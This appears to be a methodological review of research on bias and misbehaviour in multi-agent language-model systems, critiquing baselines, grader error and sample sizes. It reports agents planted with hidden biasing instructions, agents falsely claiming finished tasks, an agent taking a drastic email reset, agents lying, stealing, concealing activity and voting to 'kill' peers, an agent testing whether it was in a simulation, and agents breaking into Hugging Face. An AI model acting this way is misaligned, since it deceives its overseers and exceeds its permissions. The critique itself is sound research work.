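| Qwen3.6+ | 29.6 | 19.4 | 14.3 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that bias in several agents can add up to more than the sum of its parts. That happened in only two of the five models tested, and only Gemini's excess is clearly larger than the margins of error. In four of the five, the pipeline with three biased agents was less biased than a single biased agent working alone.

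The design explains how the combined effect of bias in Gemini agents could exceed the sum of their separate effects. When only the predicting agent is biased, an unbiased judge decides the disputed cases. When all the agents are biased, more cases are disputed, and a biased judge decides them. This can happen without any agent becoming more prejudiced. The design also shows the limits of the statistical program as a safeguard. With only the predicting agent biased, adding the program and the judge to a pipeline of just the explaining and predicting agents cut the average score from 20.5 to 5.4 points.

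Adding an explaining agent that did not have the hidden instruction lowered the effect of a biased predictor in Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, but raised it in GPT-5.4 and Gemini. When one agent worked alone, instructions to favour women had more effect in the mathematics data, where women passed more often, and instructions to favour men had more effect in the Portuguese course data, where men passed more often. An instruction that matches a pattern in the data may be easier for a model to follow or justify.

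### Mostly small changes, with a long tail

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested groups of three different models without planting any bias in them. The models predicted people's income or credit risk from a short profile, discussing each case for up to five rounds until they agreed. The researchers measured bias as the gap between men and women in accuracy or in some kind of error.

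Working in a group usually changed the accuracy gap only slightly. Relative to a member working alone, the median change was a fall of 3% for income and 8% for credit risk. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit risk, and in the worst 1% it more than doubled. In the income data, the worst 1% of gaps in precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) grew to at least ten times their original size. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a group's bias from that of its members.

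Some of this tail comes from the way they calculate change:

$$\text{change} = \frac{\text{group's gap} - \text{member's gap}}{\text{member's gap}}.$$

A gap can shrink by at most 100%, but it can grow without limit. If one group's gap goes from 1 point to 4 and another's from 4 to 1, the changes are $+300\%$ and $-75\%$, although they cancel in points. A tenfold increase may be a rise from half a point to 5 points.

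The formula also compares each group with every one of its members. One group consisted of models with accuracy gaps of 10.9, 15.8 and 8.0 points. If discussion only brought the group to their average, 11.6, the changes relative to the three members would be $+6\%$, $-27\%$ and $+45\%$. The 45% increase would count among the worst 5% of results for income, even though the group had only averaged its members' biases.

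Chance contributes to the extreme results. In one example that Madigan and colleagues highlight, three models with gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 points formed a group with a gap of 13.3 or 13.6, depending on the form of discussion. The income test used 488 people. If about a third were women, changing three or four answers about women would move the gap by 2 points.

The baseline prompt also differs. The single agent was told not to give its reasoning, while each agent in a group was asked for a reason. Part of any change, in either direction, may therefore come from writing down reasons rather than from interacting with other agents.

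### A comparison that would settle it

The four studies disagree about whether interaction makes bias grow, but they measure different things:

| Study | What counts as bias | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Any stereotyped answer | One agent, or the group's own first answers | Growth, especially in competition |
| Li and colleagues | An uneven choice among three people | The first agent in the pipeline | Growth in most models |
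| Wu and colleagues | A shift towards the group that a hidden instruction favours | The same pipeline without the instruction | Growth or shrinkage, depending on the model |
| Madigan and colleagues | A gap between men and women in accuracy or errors | Each member alone, without reasoning | Usually little change, sometimes a large rise |

The tasks differ too. Stereotype tests and forced choices give agents no good evidence, so another agent's guess can decide the answer. A financial profile contains real evidence, which may limit how far discussion moves the group. The headline figures also measure different things, since a median describes a typical group and a maximum describes the worst one found. If discussion had no effect in any of 81 settings and chance typically moved each result by 2 points, the largest increase would still be nearly 5 points.

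One experiment could remove most of these differences. In every arm, the same agents would judge the same files and be asked for reasons in the same way. In the first arm they would answer alone and vote, in the second they would reconsider alone before voting, and in the third they would read one another's answers before voting. Each file would appear twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Bias in each arm would be the share of files where only the man's version succeeds minus the share where only the woman's does.

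Discussion increases bias if this difference is further from zero in the third arm than in the second. The experimenter should report it in percentage points for every group tested, including those that showed no change. The experiment would have to be larger than most of those above, because detecting a 2-point change between two arms takes about 2,300 files if the name changes about 6% of decisions.

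Researchers could test whether the task explains the disagreement by running the experiment twice, once with real evidence in the files and once with the evidence removed. If discussion increases bias only when the evidence is removed, the stereotype studies and the financial study could both be right.

### Identities and trust

Giving an agent a social identity can make it more biased even before it interacts with other agents. On the BBQ bias benchmark, a single GPT-4.1-mini agent did worse when it represented one of the groups in the question. The drop was larger for Llama 3.1 8B, which avoided stereotypes 66.0% of the time without an identity and 49.9% of the time with one. Developers who add identities to make a group more diverse may therefore be adding bias that they could avoid by leaving the identities out.

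Nguyen and colleagues also saw that agents in conversation favoured their own group's point of view and dismissed others. Agents representing Asian groups more often linked organised crime with Korean men, while those representing Western groups more often linked it with Italian men. Both linked Africans with poverty. Shared stereotypes spread easily, while conflicting ones led agents to defend their positions harder.

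This evidence consists of examples, without a rate. The prompt also told each agent to embody its group's values and perspectives, so favouring the group may be part of the role. To measure trust between agents, an experimenter can attach the same argument to different identities and count how often readers adopt it. These invented figures show why the readers' identities have to vary as well:

| Reader | Adopts the argument from a "young" agent | Adopts it from an "old" agent |
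|---|---|---|
| "Young" agent | 50% | 26% |
| "Old" agent | 44% | 40% |

Young speakers persuade 47% of readers on average and old speakers 33%, a gap of 14 points, so agents in general trust old speakers less. Readers adopt the argument 45% of the time when the speaker shares their identity and 35% when it does not, so favouritism towards one's own group adds 10 points. An experimenter who used only young readers would see a 24-point gap between young and old speakers and could not tell how much came from each effect.

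### A minority that does not give way

A few biased agents can move a group if they hold their position while the others compromise. Suppose three unbiased agents discuss the museum's applications with a fourth that always favours men by 8 points. If the three adopt the average of all four agents' judgements in each round, their bias rises to 2 points after one round, 3.5 after two and 4.6 after three, and approaches 8. If they instead keep some independence, giving half the weight to their own first judgement and half to the average in every round, their bias never exceeds 1.6 points.

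Nguyen and colleagues gave a randomly chosen minority of agents a hidden instruction to favour or disadvantage some social group. Two such agents among 16 noticeably reduced robustness when the agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, but GPT-4o-mini was much more stable. However, they count a whole conversation as a failure if even one agent's final answer is stereotyped, so an instructed agent that obeyed would lower the score even if no other agent followed it. Counting only the uninstructed agents' answers would show whether the bias had spread.

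The researchers also compared five defences, including warnings in the prompt and false memories of having refused a harmful message. Adding more neutral agents worked best, perhaps only because the biased agents then made up a smaller share of the group. Llama's robustness stayed between 3% and 6% with every defence, although the published chart rescales these values to between 40% and 50% to fit them beside the other models.

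### Judges that pass on a preference, and whether mixing models helps

Bias can also spread when one agent judges another's work, as happens in many systems, because the judged agent then does more of whatever the judge rewarded. Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, studied this with three agents and five problem-solving strategies, such as reasoning step by step or citing evidence. The biases studied were preferences about method, so the results do not directly concern social groups.

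In each round, an agent writes two answers with different strategies, and a judge picks the better one. The software raises the winning strategy's weight by 8% and lowers the loser's by 4%, so the agent uses the winning strategy more often. Liu measures a judge's influence by how far the weights have moved after 20 rounds, as a fraction of their original size. Liu puts these values for every pair of agents in a matrix, with ones on the diagonal, and uses its largest eigenvalue as an index of spread. If every influence has the same value $\gamma$, the index for three agents is $1 + 2\gamma$.

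Any influence puts this index above 1, as Liu acknowledges. The measure also counts every movement of the weights, whether or not it is towards the judge's preference. A judge that tossed a coin would still reward some strategies more often than others by luck, and 20 rounds starting from five equal weights would give an influence of roughly 0.15 and an index of about 1.3.

Liu reports an index of 1.296 for a group that mixed GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude, which is about what coin tosses would produce. For three copies of DeepSeek with different preferences in their prompts, the paper gives 1.402 in one place and 1.299 in another. Three copies with neutral prompts had the highest index, 1.498. Liu concludes that preferences built into the model spread more strongly than those in the prompt, and that giving copies different preferences partly disrupts the preferences they share. Both conclusions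 are consistent with these figures, but without an arm with random verdicts, the experiment can't show how much preference spread in any group.

Using three judges instead of one reduced the influence by 69% on average over four repetitions. Preferences particular to each judge can cancel out, but so would some of the random variation, so this result needs the same control.

There is little evidence either way on whether mixing models helps. Okawa's mixed groups were less one-sided on average than groups of copies of one model. Liu's mixed group had either a lower index than the copies or the same one, depending on which of the two values is correct. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, lopsidedness grew to 2.04 times its starting value with GPT-4o-mini alone, 1.44 times with both models and 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1 alone. This ranking may mislead, since DeepSeek-R1 started out far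 more lopsided in the simple chain and could still have ended up more lopsided than GPT-4o-mini after growing less. All of Madigan and colleagues' groups mixed three models, and some still had a larger gap than any of their members.

Mixing models can cancel their biases only if those biases differ, which an experimenter can check before the agents interact. If one model favours men by 7 points and another favours women by 1, their average bias is 3 points towards men, although the second model alone would be less biased. If the models favour men by 7 and 5 points, the average is 6, and the museum gains little from paying for both.

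## Checking the measurement and its reach outside the laboratory

When copies of a model end a discussion in agreement, they may have influenced one another, or each may have returned to the model's default answer. A reviewer should first determine which happened, because accurate labels and a realistic scenario are of little use if the agents had no effect on one another.

### Did the agents influence each other?

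An arm in which agents reconsider alone will reveal drift, but not its source. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) separates agents' real influence on one another from three biases in the model. Topic bias is a pull towards the view the model gives when nobody has assigned it one. Agreement bias is a tendency to answer "agree" whatever the statement. Anchoring bias pulls the second speaker towards the first speaker's opening position.

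The researchers gave two copies of a model opinions between $-2$ (strongly disagree) and $+2$ (strongly agree) on a statement such as "Climate change is an important problem to address". The copies then exchanged arguments for five rounds. After each step, the researchers asked each copy for its opinion of the statement and of its negation, and kept these questions out of its memory.

Asking about both a statement and its negation reveals agreement bias. An agent answering purely from opinion would give them opposite scores. If an agent scores 1.5 on the statement and 0.5 on its negation, half the difference, 0.5, reflects its opinion, and the average, 1.0, reflects its habit of agreeing.

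Testing agents with different partners separates a partner's influence from the model's own tendency to drift. Suppose agents that start at 0 move to 0.9 after talking to a partner at $+2$, and to 0.1 after talking to a partner at $-2$. The average rise of 0.5 is the model's own drift, and the partner adds or subtracts 0.4. An experimenter who ran only the first pairing would attribute the whole 0.9 to the partner.

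Brockers and colleagues estimate all of these effects together. If agent $i$ has opinion $x_i$ and its partner has opinion $x_j$, the expected shift at step $t$ is

$$\alpha e^{-t/\tau}(x_j - x_i) + \beta_{\text{topic}}(\pm b_{\text{topic}} - x_i) + \beta_{\text{agree}}(b_{\text{agree}} - x_i) + \beta_{\text{anchor}}(x_j(0) - x_i).$$

The first term is real influence, which grows with the distance between the agents and fades at a rate set by $\tau$. Each $b$ is the opinion a bias pulls towards, and each $\beta$ is the strength of that pull. Unlike the agreement term, the topic term changes sign when the statement is negated. The anchoring term applies only to the second speaker. A later version of the study lets the biases fade too.

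The method is Bayesian. It starts with a wide range of plausible values for each strength and narrows that range using the recorded shifts. It therefore gives a range for each effect, which shows how certain the estimate is.

In the later version, which covers six models and twelve topics, the agents soon converged, often close to the view the model gave when it had no assigned opinion. Topic bias alone explained more of the shifts in opinion than any other single effect in all six models. Influence came second in most of them, and anchoring predicted very little. Influence tended to be stronger than topic bias only in the two most capable models, one GPT and one Grok. Agreement bias was strong in Llama and close to zero in GPT and Grok, while Qwen tended to disagree.

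GPT and Grok changed their opinions least, so influence made up a larger share of a smaller total change. These results therefore don't show that more capable models influence each other more. The choice of topics also affects the results. In the first version, which used three topics, agreement bias was the strongest effect in a variant of Mixtral, but with twelve topics, topic bias explained the most in that model too.

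If agents finish in the same position wherever they start, the model's usual stance may be producing the result. Agents in the networks with two competing persuaders ended up near that stance, so researchers should test those networks from different starting positions before attributing the result to the persuaders.

### Are the labels right?

A grader with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the transcripts it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain deception, and the grader catches all 20 but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags $20 + 0.05 \times 980 = 69$ transcripts, and 49 of them are honest. A paper that reported 6.9% deception would overstate the true rate of 2% more than threefold, even though the grader was right about 95% of the transcripts. Any reported rate close to the grader's error rate may be inflated in this way.

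If the experimenter knows how often the grader errs, the correction is simple. Let $r$ be the share of transcripts it flags, $f$ the share of honest transcripts it flags, and $s$ the share of deceptive transcripts it catches. The true share of deceptive transcripts is

$$p = \frac{r - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.069 - 0.05}{1 - 0.05} = 0.02.$$

To estimate $f$ and $s$, people have to label a random sample of transcripts without seeing the grader's verdict. The sample must include transcripts that the grader passed, because any lies it missed are in those. If people read all 69 flagged transcripts and 200 of the other 931, and find two missed cases among the 200, that suggests about nine missed cases in total, but the true number could plausibly be from 2 to about 30.

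Comparing two arms removes some of the grading error if the grader errs equally often in both. Longer transcripts give the grader more chances to err. If it wrongly flags one honest statement in 200, it will flag 5% of honest transcripts with ten statements and 18% of those with forty. Influence runs are often longer than baseline runs, so experimenters should validate the grader separately in each arm.

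The main result on false claims in the review settings of Smith and colleagues is that the grader flagged 3.5% of baseline transcripts and 57% of persuasion transcripts. Transcript length cannot explain this difference. Even if every baseline flag was wrong and the persuasion transcripts were four times as long, the same error rate for a given length of text would lead the grader to flag only about 13% of them.

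Smith and colleagues also had 247 people check 300 transcripts. The annotators first read each conversation without the grader's findings and answered up to four questions, such as whether the influencer had made a threat. Their answers matched the grader's 75% of the time. They then reviewed the grader's findings and accepted 76% of those about persuasion techniques and 85% of those about false claims. This second task is a less demanding test of the grader, because annotators who see a finding may simply go along with it. It also covers only what the grader flagged, so it does not measure how many false claims the grader missed.

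Human labels contain errors too. On the 53 transcripts that two people rated, the raters agreed on only 68% of the first set of questions. Across both tasks, when the two raters agreed, their answer matched the grader's 91% of the time. The researchers read 48 of the disagreements between people and the grader and found 12 clear grader errors. Almost all the others came from ambiguous definitions. For example, the grader counted an influencer's offer to change its proposal wherever the offer appeared in the conversation, while annotators stopped counting such offers once the target had rejected the proposal.

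The refusal rates are less reliable than the other figures. In the validation, annotators confirmed only 43% of the grader's flags for refusing an instruction, partly because the grader had also counted cases where the influencer declined a request from the target. Smith and colleagues therefore treat their refusal rates as upper limits.

False-claim flags are more reliable, but they still contain errors. After their audit, the researchers removed only 5,843 of 91,114 flags as errors. If the audit's error rate of 23% was typical, about 18% of the remaining flags are still wrong, close to the 15% that annotators rejected. A smaller share of transcripts than of flags will be mislabelled, because one correct flag is enough to show that a transcript contains a false claim.

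Where records exist, they are better evidence than opinions. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for deception in simulated societies of agents, then kept only the cases that the software's records confirmed. For example, if an agent claimed to have no credits, they checked its balance. This removes most false alarms but misses any lie that the records can't confirm, so the count is a minimum.

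### Would the agents behave this way in use?

Correct labels describe only what the agents did in the experiment. The agents may act differently in ordinary use, for instance because they detect that they are being tested. Smith and colleagues gave their agents neutral role names but did not otherwise control for this. They point out that the error could be in either direction, because an agent that detects a test may follow its safety training more closely or, with nothing real at stake, act more freely.

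Researchers can sometimes see in the log that an agent has recognised it is in a simulation. According to the news outlet SAN, an agent called Mira in one of the Emergence World simulations noticed mismatches between the live weather data and its three-dimensional surroundings. It then posted messages on billboards to see whether the researchers would react. Mira's assigned role was behaviour analyst, which may have encouraged it to look for hidden patterns.

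Experimenters can count such remarks and ask agents afterwards whether they suspected a test, but an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. Comparing suspicious runs with the rest is also unreliable, because the runs may differ in other ways. Varying the realism at random is more reliable. In the museum scenario, experimenters could give the agents only the policy and the painting's file in half of the runs, and add unrelated emails, files on other paintings and an unfinished memo in the other half. If approval rates differ between the two halves, the result depends on the scenario's realism, and experimenters should not apply the rate from the bare version to a real museum.

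The prompt or the tools can also encourage the behaviour under study. *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own account of its simulations, lists punching and arson with hugging and waving as tools for social interaction. The rules banned violence and arson, but providing a tool for arson suggests to the model that arson is an option. The simulation therefore tests whether a model obeys a written ban when the software offers the banned action. Few companies give their agents such an obvious way to misbehave. An experimenter could measure the effect of these tools by removing them, so that agents could do harm only by misusing ordinary tools, such as a command for transferring credits.

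Results are also specific to the model version tested. Smith and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 in four settings and Opus 4.7 in the research setting, because each was the newest Opus when they ran that part. A difference between the research setting and the other four could therefore come from the model as well as the task. Newer models can behave very differently. In Anthropic's shared-workspace experiment, Opus 4.6 seldom reached a truce, while Mythos 5 nearly always did. A paper should give the exact version and the dates of the runs, and readers should be wary of conclusions about "Claude" or "GPT" in general.

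### What an open trial can establish

Researchers can avoid some of the artificiality by giving agents real accounts and letting people use them freely. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues did this with six agents for two weeks in *Agents of Chaos*. Each agent had almost unlimited control of its own virtual machine, along with lasting memory, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

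In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a password secret and later to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed a "nuclear" option, asked for confirmation, and reset its email client, which cut off its access to its mail. In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the machine showed otherwise. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another.

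Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, which takes only one clear case. They did not try to estimate how often the failures happen. Ten security breaches in 50 attempts would be a much higher rate than ten in 5,000, but nobody planned or counted the attempts in a way that would give a rate. The results also can't be used to rank the two models. The four agents running on Kimi K2.5 were on one Discord server, and the two running on Claude Opus 4.6 were on another with a different owner, so any difference could come from the model, the owner or the visitors.

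The setting was also partly artificial. The researchers invited attacks and ignored the software's guidance against giving untrusted people access to an agent. Humans started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the features that let them work unprompted. The trial is therefore better evidence of how agents behave under attack than of what they do to one another when left alone.

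### One world per model

Emergence AI, a startup, left its agents alone for longer. It created five simulated worlds with ten agents each and ran them for 15 days. Agents could vote on laws, trade credits and die if they ran out of energy. Four worlds each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. The researchers counted punches, thefts and arson as crimes:

| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
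|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (the world ended after about 4 days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all died within 7 days) |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

Fortune called Claude "the safest" in the headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026). Emergence AI, which ran the simulations, says it does not present the results as causal claims about the models. It ran each world several times and says the broad pattern was the same each time, but the published figures come from one run per world.

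One run of each model shows that ten Gemini 3 Flash agents can commit hundreds of forbidden acts in this world and that ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents can get through 15 days without any, but it doesn't show how often either would happen. The ten agents don't provide ten independent observations, because a single theft may set off a chain of retaliation. If two models each had a 50% chance of collapse, one run of each would give different outcomes half the time. With five runs of each, chance would produce five collapses for one model and none for the other only about 0.2% of the time, so it would be a very poor explanation for that result. Emergence AI could strengthen its case considerably by publishing the crime and survival counts for every run.

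The crime totals also depend on how long the agents lived. Gemini's world had almost four times as many crimes as Grok's, but both averaged about 46 a day. GPT-5-mini's agents committed few crimes, but they died because they failed to take the actions needed to survive, so their low count is weak evidence of good judgement. Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime in the mixed world levelled off because the behaviour had ended naturally or the agents had begun to restrain one another. A plainer explanation is that fewer agents were left to commit crimes, since by the company's own account the levelling off came when seven of the ten agents died. Crimes per living agent per day would be a better measure than total crimes.

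Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed world but not in the Claude-only world. Emergence AI concludes that safety is a property of the "ecosystem" as well as the model, and SAN reports that the researchers think the result "proves" this. One counterexample is enough to show that good behaviour among copies of the same model doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, but it doesn't show that Claude agents learned crime from their neighbours. They may have been short of energy, retaliating against thieves, or playing roles that made theft more useful. An experimenter could separate these explanations by running many mixed worlds, rotating the roles among the models, and adding a world where Claude agents lose the same amount of energy by accident.

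A second round of simulations added shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents in one scenario accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The researchers also said that agents tried to conceal their activities. These events cannot be attributed to the shocks without matching worlds that had no shocks, because agents in the first round had already voted to remove another agent.

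Agents have also recruited one another outside experiments designed to test for this behaviour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documented it in its August 2026 report on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### A checklist for a new paper

1. What is the baseline? It should have the same models, number of turns and computing budget, and lack only the factor under study.
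2. How many independent cases are there? Count scenarios and separate groups. A thousand messages from one group are still one case.
3. Do agents end up in the same place wherever they start? If so, suspect the model's own habits before crediting influence.
4. Who checked the labels? People should have read a random sample from every arm, including transcripts that the grader passed.
5. Is the reported rate well above the grader's error rate?
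6. Does a role, a rule or a tool in the prompt suggest the behaviour that the paper reports?
7. Did the researchers look for signs that agents recognised the test, or vary how realistic it was?
8. Which exact model versions did they use, and when?
9. Does the paper claim that something can happen, how often it happens, or why? One case can support the first claim. The second needs a count of all the attempts, and the third needs a comparison in which only the supposed cause changes.
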